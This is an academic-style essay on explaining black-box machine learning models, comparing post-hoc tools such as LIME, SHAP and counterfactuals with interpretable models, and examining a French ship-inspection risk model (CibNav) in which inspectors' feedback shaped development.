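# Explaining Black-Box Models: Should Explanation Follow Development or Shape It?

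## What the pipeline view is, and the two kinds of explanation in it

Machine learning is a way of making software in which people supply examples and a learning algorithm uses them to work out a rule for making predictions. The resulting program, called a model, takes in facts about a case (a patient, a loan applicant, a ship) and returns a score or a category. Its rule can involve millions of numbers, and the people who must act on an output often cannot see why the model produced it. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to make such outputs understandable. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) trace interest in explainable data-driven algorithms back to at least the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, an early kind of program that reasoned from explicit rules.

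The pipeline view is a common picture in which explanation comes after development and leaves the model as it was. Developers build a black-box model, then explain it with XAI tools such as LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals. Finally, someone explains it in plain terms to lay users. The philosopher Maël Pégny lists these three steps in *The Relations between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms*, a 2020 draft that reports on algorithms in the French administration, but he rejects the list as naive. He reached this conclusion from one of those algorithms, a system for choosing which ships to inspect.

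A critic drew up this list, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to anyone, and the view's defenders mostly argue for parts of it. The computer scientists Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for keeping explanations separate from the model, which supports the break between building and explaining. But they also grant that a designer who understands a model's predictions is better placed to improve it by changing its inputs, tuning it or replacing it, so explanations can feed back into development. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, defend a different part. They hold that a person subject to an automated decision can get a useful explanation without any account of the model's internal logic, which leaves open how developers should work.

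### Black boxes and the tools for explaining them

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units, are the standard example of complexity. The philosophers Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists may know every parameter of such a network and still not understand how it behaves, because the units interact in such complex ways. A secret model may be simple, and clear to the company that made it. Sokol and Flach therefore treat opacity as a matter of degree that depends on the audience and what it already knows.

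A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after a model is trained. The method measures how the model's outputs vary with its inputs, without using information about how the model works inside.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features removed, and runs the black box on every copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, giving most weight to the copies that resemble the original. Specifically, it picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the black box, π measures closeness to the case, L is g's error in imitating f near the case, and Ω penalises complexity. In the paper's example, a model predicts that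 a patient has flu, and LIME shows sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

Like LIME, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) produces feature attributions, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the prediction one would make knowing nothing about the case. They add the inputs one by one and record how much each changes the prediction. If inputs interact, these changes depend on the order in which the inputs are added, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The averages are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a given way of representing missing inputs, this is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the shares and the base value sum to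 the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input's contribution grows or stays the same.

A counterfactual explanation states how the output would change if an input were different, rather than assigning each input a share of the output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. This kind of explanation relies on the idea of the "closest possible world", the smallest change that would bring about the desired result. They add that the smallest change is not always the most useful one, since some facts about a person are easier to alter than others, and that several counterfactuals may be more useful than one.

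### One ship through the three steps

An invented example shows the whole sequence. A maritime authority wants to decide which ships to inspect. Its developers train a model on past accident reports, with two inputs. L is 1 for a long ship and 0 for a short one. A is 1 if earlier inspections found major anomalies and 0 if they did not. The trained model computes

score = 2L + 3A + 4LA

and the authority inspects every ship that scores 5 or more. The term 4LA means that length and anomalies together raise the score by more than the two do separately. Nobody who can see so short a formula would call it a black box, so suppose that the developers keep it secret and that everyone else can only enter a ship and read off its score. That completes the first step.

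A long ship with past anomalies scores 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Explaining the 9 with Shapley values requires a baseline, and the simplest is a short ship with a clean record, which scores 0. We can get from the baseline to this ship in two orders, changing either the length or the record first.

| Order | Added by length | Added by anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Length first | 2 (from 0 to 2) | 7 (from 2 to 9) |
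| Anomalies first | 6 (from 3 to 9) | 3 (from 0 to 3) |
| Average | 4 | 5 |

So the Shapley values are 4 for length and 5 for anomalies, which sum to 9. These values depend on the baseline. If the baseline is instead the average score in a fleet where half the ships are long and, independently, half have anomalies, the base value is 3.5, and the shares for the same ship under the same model are 2.5 for length and 3 for anomalies.

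The interaction is harder to capture with a LIME-style fit, because no weighted sum of L and A can reproduce it. If all four possible ships count equally, the best fit is −1 + 4L + 5A, which gives this ship 8 where the model gives 9. If the short ship with a clean record gets zero weight because it resembles this ship least, the fit becomes −4 + 6L + 7A. That formula is exact for the other three ships but badly wrong for the omitted one, which it scores at −4. Lundberg and Lee proved that one weighting makes such a fit return the Shapley values. Here that weighting forces the formula to be exact for this ship and for the baseline, and yields 4L + 5A.

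The counterfactual is easier to work out. Without the anomalies, the score would be 2 and the authority would not inspect the ship. It would also not inspect a short ship with the same anomalies, which would score 3. Each change affects only one input, but an owner can influence a ship's future record and can do very little about its length.

In the last step, someone at the authority writes to the shipowner: "We will inspect your ship because it is long and earlier inspections found major anomalies. If its record were clean, we would not inspect it now." The letter leaves out the numbers, the baseline and the exact form of the interaction. These omissions are probably not a fault, because Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another and concluded that they rarely expect the complete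 cause of an event and usually settle on one or two causes.

### Faithfulness, and what the letter leaves open

Everything in the letter is true of the model. This property is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They also exclude human opinion from tests of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not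 need the explanation.

Matching the outputs is not enough for faithfulness either. Suppose every long ship in the fleet has a powerful engine and no short ship does. An explanation based on engine power would then reproduce every score but would be false, because engine power is not an input to the model. Rudin makes this objection to explanations of recidivism scores that mention race, since the model may use only age and criminal record, which correlate with race.

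Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it doesn't match the model. They ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of inputs. The formula −4 + 6L + 7A, for example, is faithful to the scores around one ship and useless elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues, who built LIME, similarly accept that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model, so they aim for a match near one case. How closely real tools match the model is a disputed empirical question.

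Even if the explanation is perfectly faithful, the letter doesn't establish whether long ships have more accidents. The developers trained the model on accident reports, which depend on captains' willingness to file them. Suppose 10 in every 100 ships have an accident each year, whatever their length, but captains of long ships report nine of every ten accidents and captains of short ships report three. The data will show an accident rate three times as high for long ships. A model trained on the data will give weight to length, the Shapley value for length will describe that weight correctly, and the authority will send its inspectors to the wrong ships. More queries to the model cannot uncover the mistake, because every answer comes from the same formula, but a ship inspector who knows how captains behave might spot it at once.

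Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say a counterfactual explanation describes what the decision-maker believes, which need not match reality. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The trust would vanish if the birthday were different, but that tells us nothing about who deserves trust. Rudin makes the same distinction when she notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. An account of why ships have accidents would explain the phenomenon itself, but no step in the pipeline produces such an account.

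### Scientific and pedagogical explanation

The table of Shapley values and the letter to the owner serve different readers. Pégny distinguishes between scientific explanations, which help specialists understand how a system behaves, and pedagogical explanations, which explain the system or one of its outputs to people without technical training in it. As a working hypothesis, he treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Counterfactuals are a good reason to do so, since developers and shipowners can both use them. Ship inspectors are another reason, because they are domain experts (people who know the subject a model is about) but may know nothing about computing.

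Separating the two kinds of explanation is useful because an algorithm can be easy to explain technically and hard to explain in plain language. Pégny's clearest cases involve no machine learning. The French housing tax followed plain rules that a computer scientist would call transparent, yet a member of parliament told a hearing in 2017 that he had never been able to understand how his own bill was calculated. The program that ranks patients for heart transplants in France is essentially a list of if-then rules. One of its inputs is the glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys work. A lay reader who has learned what the term means will still wonder why kidneys matter in a decision about hearts. Kidney failure is an emergency in itself, and a failing heart damages the kidneys, so their condition is also a sign of the heart's. This is medical knowledge that no analysis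 of the code would supply. If a plain-language explanation needs knowledge of the subject that the technical explanation does not contain, it is more than a translation of the technical one.

Philosophers of science mostly use "scientific explanation" for explanations of phenomena, such as why the sky is blue, and Pégny warns them against reading that tradition into his term. Miller uses the term in a third way, contrasting scientific explanations, which concern general relationships, with everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened. The Shapley values of 4 and 5 are a scientific explanation in Pégny's sense, even though they contain no knowledge about accidents at sea, but a philosopher of science would hesitate to call them one.

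Pégny also draws a separate distinction between explaining an output and explaining the algorithm. Explaining an output is simpler, because parts of the algorithm may not affect the case. For example, the owner of a long ship with a clean record can understand a score of 2 without knowing about the interaction term. Pégny conjectures that the public usually wants explanations of outputs. If so, algorithms could become more complicated and people could still get the explanations they want. He says this conjecture still needs systematic testing.

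His other distinction starts from Miller's finding that explanations are contrastive. Miller argues that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative. Pégny applies this to the design of algorithms. A descriptive explanation covers what an algorithm does, including what it would do with other inputs. A contrastive explanation covers why the algorithm is as it is, when it could have been different. Pégny's use of "contrastive" is therefore narrower than Miller's. The owner's question "why inspect my ship rather than leave it alone?" is contrastive in Miller's sense, but the counterfactual that answers it is descriptive in Pégny's, because it changes the ship and holds the algorithm fixed. "Why does the score depend on length, and not on the ship's age?" is contrastive in both senses. People ask such questions unprompted, as at a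 workshop on the housing tax, where the discussion turned to why the calculation ignored nearby public transport, although the tax helped to fund the local authorities that pay for that transport.

The designers' reasons can answer a contrastive question about an ordinary program, but part of the answer for a machine learning system lies in its training, where there may have been no reasons. Pégny recalls a French lawsuit against Google, whose search box had suggested the word "Jew" after the names of public figures. The company replied that the software learned continuously from what users typed. Nobody could have explained the suggestions by studying only the finished system's inputs and outputs. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all take the model as given, so their explanations are descriptive. Pégny does not count this against them, since we have to know what an algorithm does before we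 can ask why it does not do something else. If the answer to that second question is that length is in the model because of how captains file reports, the developers have grounds to change the model.

### Four positions

Ribeiro and colleagues favour building the model first and explaining it afterwards, so that developers can use whatever model predicts best and fit the explanation to each audience. Pégny wants developers to explain while they build, because the people who receive an explanation may know things about the subject that should change the model. Rudin holds that for high-stakes decisions developers should give up explaining black boxes and build an interpretable model, whose form they restrict so that people can see directly how it reaches its predictions. The philosophers Zednik and Boelsen, whose work Beisbart and Räz summarise, treat explanation as part of scientific investigation,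 a way to find out what a model represents and to form hypotheses about the world.

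## The case for building first and explaining afterwards

The case for explaining afterwards rests on methods that Ribeiro and colleagues call "model-agnostic", which work on any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. Some researchers would restrict developers to models that people can read, but Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this reduces flexibility, accuracy and usability.

### Free choice of model and of explanation

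The choice of model matters most when the data are complicated. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that any short list of rules could accurately judge whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion, because the vocabulary is so large and a word like "not" changes the meaning of the words around it so much. Images and sound raise the same difficulty. Ribeiro and colleagues describe interpretable models for such tasks as "inherently crippled by the need to be understandable", since people can take in only so much at once. Rudin disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, but the rest of the argument does not depend on whether they are.

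An interpretable model usually comes with one kind of explanation, such as a set of rules or a graph, and its developers have to fix the level of detail in advance. But people differ in how much detail they can use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. If the explanation is separate from the model, developers can give one person a sentence and another a long table without retraining the model. They can also answer different questions. A customer may only want to know what counted in favour of a prediction, while a developer looking for a fault also needs to know what counted against it.

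The explanation does not have to use the model's own inputs. Many text-processing programs use word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words but mean nothing to a reader. Even a short formula over these numbers would be unreadable, so LIME uses whole words in its explanations instead.

Separation also makes models easier to replace and compare. Users can keep the kind of explanation they already know how to read when developers install a better model, and developers can compare a new model with the one in use. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrate this with two models and the sentence "This is not bad." One model adds up weights for single words, and the other is a neural network that processes the whole sentence. Both explanations show a bar for each word. For the network, "not" and "bad" both get positive bars because it responds to the two words together, and the explanation splits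 that joint effect between them. The weighted sums in the ship example split the interaction term in the same way.

This example also shows a drawback that they admit. "Bad" counts in favour here but would count against in most sentences, so explanations of single predictions can conflict, and it may be hard to understand the whole model from them. They also concede that some fields may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, which could rule out a black box altogether. Finally, they admit that feedback is harder to use, because although people can tell developers to remove a bad input, finer corrections are easier to make in a model whose parts are visible. This is awkward for the pipeline view, because keeping the explanation separate from the model lets it fit any model but also makes it harder to use what people learn from it to improve the model.

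### Models already in use, and models under audit

Often the model already exists and nobody is offering an interpretable one. A hospital that buys a diagnostic device cannot redesign it, so any explanation has to come afterwards. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), who oppose post-hoc explanation, note in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that a substantial proportion of the machine learning devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are black boxes. Anyone who demands explanations of these devices today is therefore demanding post-hoc explanations, which they take as a reason to be wary of the demand. A defender can reply that doctors are using the devices anyway and that partial information is better than none. That reply justifies seeking explanations for a device the hospital already owns, but it doesn't justify choosing a black box next time.

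An outsider can also use model-agnostic methods to check a developer's work. A company that explains its own model has a stake in the result and some freedom to shape it. In the ship example, changing only the baseline changed the share attributed to length. An auditor who picks the baseline and the test cases takes that choice away from the company. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, lists two advantages that an auditor would need: the methods require only inputs and outputs, and the same method can be applied to different models. The philosopher Will Fleisher, writing in 2022, values feature attributions partly because they can reveal that a loan model gives heavy weight to race or gender, which an auditor would look for. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss designers and users rather than auditors, but the argument follows easily from their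 premises.

It has limits, though. The auditor depends on the company for access to the model, and a company that could recognise the auditor's artificial test cases might make its model behave well only on those cases. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that post-hoc explanations don't achieve their purpose when the parties have opposed interests.

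### The rationalisation objection and Fleisher's reply

Babic and colleagues object that a post-hoc explanation comes from a different, simpler model than the one that made the decision, so its reasons may not be the real ones. They call such explanations "fool's gold" because they leave people thinking they understand the black box better when they do not. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog post discussing their article, raises testing as the alternative to explaining, with randomised trials for high-risk uses.

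Fleisher first restates the objection in a form that is easier to defend. According to this version, an explaining model probably gives no significant understanding of the black box, because it computes a different function and disagrees with the black box on some inputs. Fleisher grants both facts. LIME fits a weighted sum to a network that computes a different kind of function, and some disagreement is unavoidable, since a simple model that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary. But he rejects the inference, because the same reasoning would imply that much of science gives no significant understanding either.

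The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. No gas is like that, yet a student who learns the law understands gases better.

Fleisher's other example is a model that departs further from the facts. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which players who return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and interacts only in pairs. These false assumptions are useful because they remove complications that would otherwise hide the pattern.

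Philosophers call deliberate misrepresentations of this kind idealisations, and Fleisher argues that LIME's simplifications serve the same purposes. They make the system simple enough to grasp. They also flag what is irrelevant by setting it to zero, as the gas law does with the forces between molecules and LIME does when it greys out every part of a photograph except the cat's face. They also isolate the pattern that someone cares about. LIME concentrates on small changes to a case, so it may leave out an input that would matter only if it changed enormously. A loan applicant loses little by this, since the changes she might achieve, such as a modest rise in income, are small.

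For Fleisher, it is enough for understanding that a person accepts an explanation containing causal information and can use that information. By "cause" he means that changing one thing, with the others held fixed, changes the result. So an applicant can understand that a higher income would have got her the loan, and act on it, without knowing anything about the network's layers.

### Idealisations with known limits

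Users of an explanation often don't know where it fails, whereas physicists know where the ideal gas law does. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it adds terms for the size of the molecules and their attraction, and anyone can use it to calculate the error in the ideal law. At 0 °C, the ideal law overstates the volume of carbon dioxide by about half a per cent at atmospheric pressure and by about 13 per cent at twenty times that pressure. An engineer can check the pressure and decide whether the ideal law is accurate enough.

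The equivalent for an explanation would be a statement of how far its fit extends. With only four possible ships, we could test each formula on every one. Thirty yes-or-no inputs would give more than a billion possible ships, so a tool could test only a sample. A new sample can give a different explanation, which the practitioners' survey lists as a disadvantage. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that developers could use LIME's measure of its own error to show explanations only when the fit is good, but the letter to the shipowner would not include that measure.

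The comparison is weakest on flagging. A physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero knows that it isn't really zero, but a loan applicant who sees no mention of her postcode cannot tell whether it had no effect, had a small one, or was left out because the tool reports only five inputs. Fleisher's account of flagging relies on a competent user who spots the falsehood at once, which people who receive plain-language explanations usually can't do.

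Explanations have one advantage over scientific models, because someone with access to a black box can query it as often as they like, whereas scientists in many fields have to wait for the next case to occur. Checking the limits of an explanation should therefore be comparatively easy, and failing to check them looks like a correctable fault in practice. This fits Fleisher's claim, which is only that no objection in principle rules out understanding. He accepts that LIME and SHAP often appear to disagree about the same decision and that successful uses may be rare at present. A hospital could agree with all of this and still have good reason to heed Babic and colleagues' warning.

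### Páez on why understanding needs approximate models

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further than Fleisher by arguing that approximate models are necessary for understanding a black box. Philosophers have traditionally required every part of an explanation to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for a deep neural network, because its outputs do not trace back to particular causal paths that a person could follow. He concludes that researchers should aim for understanding, which is compatible with some falsehood. For example, a subway map helps passengers understand the network better by distorting distances and tunnel positions, as long as its lines, stations and intersections are correct.

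He requires that the approximate model fit the black box well enough, that its users know its limits, and that the people it is meant for be able to follow it. He quotes Mittelstadt and colleagues, who say that a local approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to someone who does not know where it fails. They also complained in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or fully describing where they are valid.

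Páez argues that to understand why a model made a single decision, we need some grasp of the model, at least in the region of that decision. He compares this to understanding climate. Someone who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but does not understand why unless they can also say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. Answering such questions requires some grasp of how the atmosphere works.

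For this reason Páez has little confidence in methods such as LIME, which in his view only record how outputs vary with inputs. These methods give what psychologists call functional understanding. A functional explanation of why an alarm clock rings is that its owner set it for seven, while a mechanistic one is that a circuit closed. Páez thinks that a user who settles for functional understanding is treating the model as an oracle. Such a user cannot tell whether the patterns in past data will hold in future, and has little information to use when someone must answer for a harmful decision.

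Fleisher and Páez agree that useful explanations can be partly false but disagree about LIME. But Páez's line between the two kinds of method is hard to draw, because the approximations he prefers, such as a decision tree fitted to a black box, can also come from inputs and outputs alone. A tree that covers many cases lets users answer more what-if questions than a sum that covers one, but this seems to be a difference of degree.

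### The defence in medicine

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations do not replicate a black box's reasoning but argue that they still help doctors. They point out that human experts often cannot report how they really reached a judgement, yet we rely on their explanations.

The most direct evidence that advocates of explaining afterwards have is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists used a black-box model to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Radiologists who also saw which regions of the image had influenced the output were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the output alone. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The study did not measure whether the highlighting was faithful to what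 the network computed, but it is hard to see how it would have had this effect if the two were unrelated.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. They count this as functional understanding, and they quote Páez in support. He says an explanation need not represent the model truthfully, but he regards functional understanding as too limited a goal.

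Their remaining argument is about justification. A doctor who follows or overrides a system has to be able to defend her choice. An explanation gives her some evidence, which is stronger if she also knows who designed the system, what training data it used and how reliable it has been. In a footnote, they accept that a good justification need not state the actual reason for a decision, and that this causes problems. For example, a manager who is really worried about his own role might reject a technical improvement for lack of money. Lack of money is a good justification, but finding the money will not change his mind. Similarly, if a post-hoc explanation names the wrong input, a patient who acts on it will get the same result as before.

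Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations can lead doctors to rely too heavily on a system, can be biased themselves, and may fail to reveal that a model depends on a spurious feature, an input that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. They cite one study in which people working with an AI system did worse with explanations than without them. They reply that human explanations have similar faults and that developers can reduce the danger, for example by making doctors record their own judgement, or wait thirty seconds, before they see the system's output. The comparison with human experts has limits, because a device can repeat one misleading explanation in every hospital that uses it. Hatherley and colleagues reject the idea of a "silver bullet" and also want training for clinicians and monitoring of devices after they reach the market.

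### The defence in science

Doctors want help with a decision, but scientists often want to learn about the world, which is harder to do from an explanation of a model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc methods can contribute to scientific knowledge on two conditions. Researchers must combine the model's behaviour and the explanation with expert knowledge and empirical tests ("mediated understanding"), and they must state the limits within which a simplified explanation holds ("bounded factivity").

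His example is a study by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained models on images of pancreas tissue to investigate type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has centred on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve structures. The analysis also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance between fat cells and islets and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, the two were significantly closer in patients with diabetes. This suggests that fat cells may affect the islets, though a difference in distance does not prove it.

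The explanation was useful here because it gave the researchers something to measure, which departs from a strict sequence. In Oh's account, experts' knowledge of the disease guides the choice of explanation method, and researchers use the results of empirical tests to refine the method and choose further model behaviour to examine. He doesn't say that anyone must change the model, so building and explaining can remain separate stages. But explaining now includes testing and revision, as well as translating the results for the public.

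Oh admits that he relies mainly on one case and cannot yet say how to measure whether the stated limits are good enough. He also confines his defence to models that researchers can inspect. This excludes a hospital's proprietary device, although such devices are among the main reasons for explaining afterwards.

He and a co-author later identified a further limit of post-hoc explanation. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) ask whether a reliable model and a faithful explanation together show how a phenomenon works. They write the chain as f ← h ← g, where f is the phenomenon, h is the model that approximates it and g is the explanation that approximates the model. Tests of reliability compare h's predictions with what happens, and tests of faithfulness compare g with h. Neither test checks whether h reaches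 its results the way f does, so even perfect scores on both would not show that the explanation describes how the phenomenon works.

In the ship example, suppose now that captains report every accident and that long ships really do have more, but only because they sail in crowded waters. A model that uses length will predict well, and a faithful explanation will show that it relies on length. But building shorter ships for the same routes would not reduce accidents.

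Oh and Jin conclude that the chain can support claims about how a phenomenon might work but cannot by itself show how it does work. Even claims about how it might work need outside support from existing theory, from systems whose structure scientists already know, or from a test on the phenomenon itself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring explanations in fields such as medicine to be scientific and grounded in empirical fact from the start. If Oh and Jin are right, a post-hoc explanation cannot meet that standard without evidence from elsewhere. They leave open what would count as good corroboration.

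## The case for explaining while building

In the pancreas study, researchers used an explanation to decide what to measure next but did not change the model. The developers of CibNav, a French system that scores commercial ships for accident risk, explained their model to ship inspectors while still building it. The inspectors' replies led the developers to question their data, reconsider their inputs and look for a different kind of model. CibNav is Pégny's main evidence that explanation should be part of development.

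### What the inspectors told the developers

French officials used to check commercial ships at regular intervals. From 2012, they kept these visits but also targeted small cargo ships and fishing vessels using about ten parameters, such as type, age and history, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale. A later reform set out to end regular visits for most small ships. *Réforme de l'inspection des navires* (2018), the trade union CFDT-UFETAM's notes on a meeting with the maritime administration, describes a plan to inspect ships under 24 metres by targeting alone. Officials would decide which ships to visit using a risk score for each ship from CibNav.

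Pégny's account comes from Quentin Loridant, the data scientist in charge of the model. Loridant used explanations first of all as a sanity check. He worried that the model might rely on a spurious feature, which someone who knows ships would spot sooner than he would. Pégny reports that this worry made explainability a core part of the work from the start, rather than a legal formality to deal with after training. He gives no example of a spurious feature caught this way.

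The second use was to reinterpret results. An early model gave great importance to length, predicting higher risk for longer ships. The inspectors agreed that length mattered but thought the model exaggerated its importance, because captains of small ships report far fewer incidents than captains of large ones. Loridant could not have guessed this from the data, and he began to investigate a possible bias. Pégny does not report what the investigation found, or whether the weight on length fell.

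Ordinary testing would not have exposed this fault, because correcting it can make a model look worse. In the earlier example, the reports show 9 accidents per 100 long ships and 3 per 100 short ones, although the true figure is 10 for both. A model that predicts 9 and 3 matches the reports exactly, while one that predicts 10 for both differs from the reports by 1 and 7. A developer who compares the two models on past reports will choose the wrong one. The inspectors' remark gave the direction of the error but not its size. To correct for it, the developers would also need to know what share of accidents each group reports, perhaps by comparing the reports with rescue records.

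Third, the inspectors proposed adding crew turnover as an input. The developers had described each ship by technical facts: its length, engine power, year of construction, and the anomalies and major anomalies found at recent inspections. The inspectors said that life on board was also a key factor in accidents, and high turnover usually indicates tough conditions. Pégny says that the inspectors' causal intuitions led the developers to rethink how the model represented the problem.

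The inspectors mostly wanted to know how much each input had contributed to a score, and how the score would change if, say, the ship were shorter. Loridant made these questions central to his work. His written documentation was much less successful, and hardly anyone looked at the list of rules he had written by hand to approximate one of his models. He also wanted inspectors to be able to argue with the model. His motto was "I understand you if I can prove you wrong". An inspector who wrongly overrides a score has to defend that choice, and Loridant hoped that a good explanation would give her the arguments to do so. When Pégny wrote, nobody yet knew whether the explanations helped inspectors in this way.

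### From a decision tree to an Explainable Boosting Machine

The developers trained other models on the same data to understand their original model better. They compare three of these other models in *Interprétabilité des algorithmes*, an undated set of slides.

The developers began with a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a ship, such as whether it is longer than 15 metres. Each answer leads to another question or to a score. A small tree is easy to read, but this one grew to a depth of 49, so at least one route to a score passed through 49 questions. An input can come up several times along such a route, with a different threshold each time, and its effect depends on the answers to the other questions. The developers could still see which inputs were important, but they list weak performance and the difficulty of analysing each input's effect as drawbacks.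 Pégny reports that they struggled to see how a given factor would change a given score. Their slides present SHAP, a post-hoc tool, as a way around some of these limits, even though the literature treats decision trees as the standard example of an interpretable model.

Their second model was a generalized additive model, or GAM. It has the form

score = β + f₁(length) + f₂(engine power) + f₃(year of construction) + …

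where β is a constant and each f is a curve learned from the data. In an ordinary weighted sum every curve would be a straight line. A GAM lets the curves bend, usually with a penalty that keeps them from following every irregularity in the data. If the curve for length has a height of 0.5 at 12 metres and 1.2 at 20 metres, then a 20-metre ship would score 0.7 less if it were 12 metres long, whatever its other inputs. This answers the inspectors' question directly, whereas in the tree the answer could differ for every ship.

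The price of this simplicity is that a GAM cannot represent interactions between inputs, such as the term 4LA in the ship example.

The third model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), also called Boosted GA²M, deals with this by adding terms for selected pairs of inputs. A term for length and anomalies together could reproduce the 4LA exactly. The learning algorithm starts from a constant score and fits a very small tree that uses only one input, say length, to predict the remaining errors. It adds a fraction of that tree's prediction to the model, then does the same with the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Because each step is small, the first input cannot absorb an effect that belongs to another. The algorithm then adds up all the trees that used length to get one stepped curve for length, and does the same for every other input. Finally, it picks the pairs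 of inputs that would most reduce the remaining error and learns a table of values for each pair.

The slides report a root mean squared error of 1.78 for both the GAM and the EBM. This is the square root of the average squared error across the ships. The developers don't state the range of the score, so we can't judge from this figure alone whether 1.78 is large. They give no figure for the tree.

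The reported errors of the GAM and the EBM were equal, so the developers had no reason to prefer either on accuracy. They describe the GAM as not very user-friendly and complain that, unlike the EBM's graphs, it did not show how the ships were distributed over the values of each input. The distribution can show an inspector when, for example, a steep rise in the curve for very long ships is based on only a handful of them. However, the EBM's documentation was poor, and the developers could not see how it smoothed its curves. They list being able to remove certain biases as an advantage of both models. Because each input has its own curve, a developer can flatten the one for length without retraining the rest.

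They chose the EBM. This may be better evidence for Pégny's view than the inspectors' comments, because it shows that the need to explain affected which model they chose and not just its details.

### One developer's account

Most of the CibNav story comes from one developer, who had an interest in presenting his work as open to its users. Pégny recorded his account in an April 2020 draft, when deployment had just begun and feedback was arriving slowly.

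The best reply is that Pégny needs only one case to show that information can flow back from explanation to development. The Direction des affaires maritimes' *Point d'étapes réforme inspection des navires* (2021) also offers some support. In it, officials described the CibNav algorithm as finalised but planned four more months of training and user feedback, workshops with the inspection centres and work on bias in the model. They expected a corrected version to follow. The administration therefore intended to keep revising the model in response to its users, although this does not confirm what particular inspectors said about length or turnover.

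A single case cannot show how often this happens. Pégny also does not show that the model improved. He gives no error figures from before and after the changes, and such figures could mislead, as the reporting example shows. A fair test would need a record of accidents that does not depend on captains' reports.

A further objection to the turnover suggestion is that asking users what a program should take into account is ordinary good practice. An inspector could have mentioned crew turnover before any model existed, if asked "What makes a ship dangerous?" Pégny partly concedes this when he says that regular exchanges with users are familiar to anyone who knows agile development, in which programmers build software in short stages and revise it with the people who will use it.

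The inspectors had to know what was in the model before they could notice what was missing, but a list of inputs would have been enough, and developers can write one before training. Pégny counts such a list as a form of explanation, which makes his claim easier to defend but less interesting. The weight on length is a better example because it came from the training, and nobody could object that it was too large until somebody displayed it. A good interviewer might still have learned about under-reporting by asking how reliable the accident records were, but she would have had to think of the question, whereas the explanation prompted it. To measure how much the explanation added, one would have to ask two groups of inspectors for advice and show only one group the model's behaviour.

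### Whether the final model was a black box

Pégny calls the EBM a black box because it is fairly complex and Loridant admitted that some parts of it were obscure to him. Most researchers in the field would disagree. The EBM comes in a software package called *interpret*, whose makers describe the EBM as a "glassbox" model. The project's public code repository, Entrepreneur d'intérêt général's *cibnav*, lists *interpret* as a requirement.

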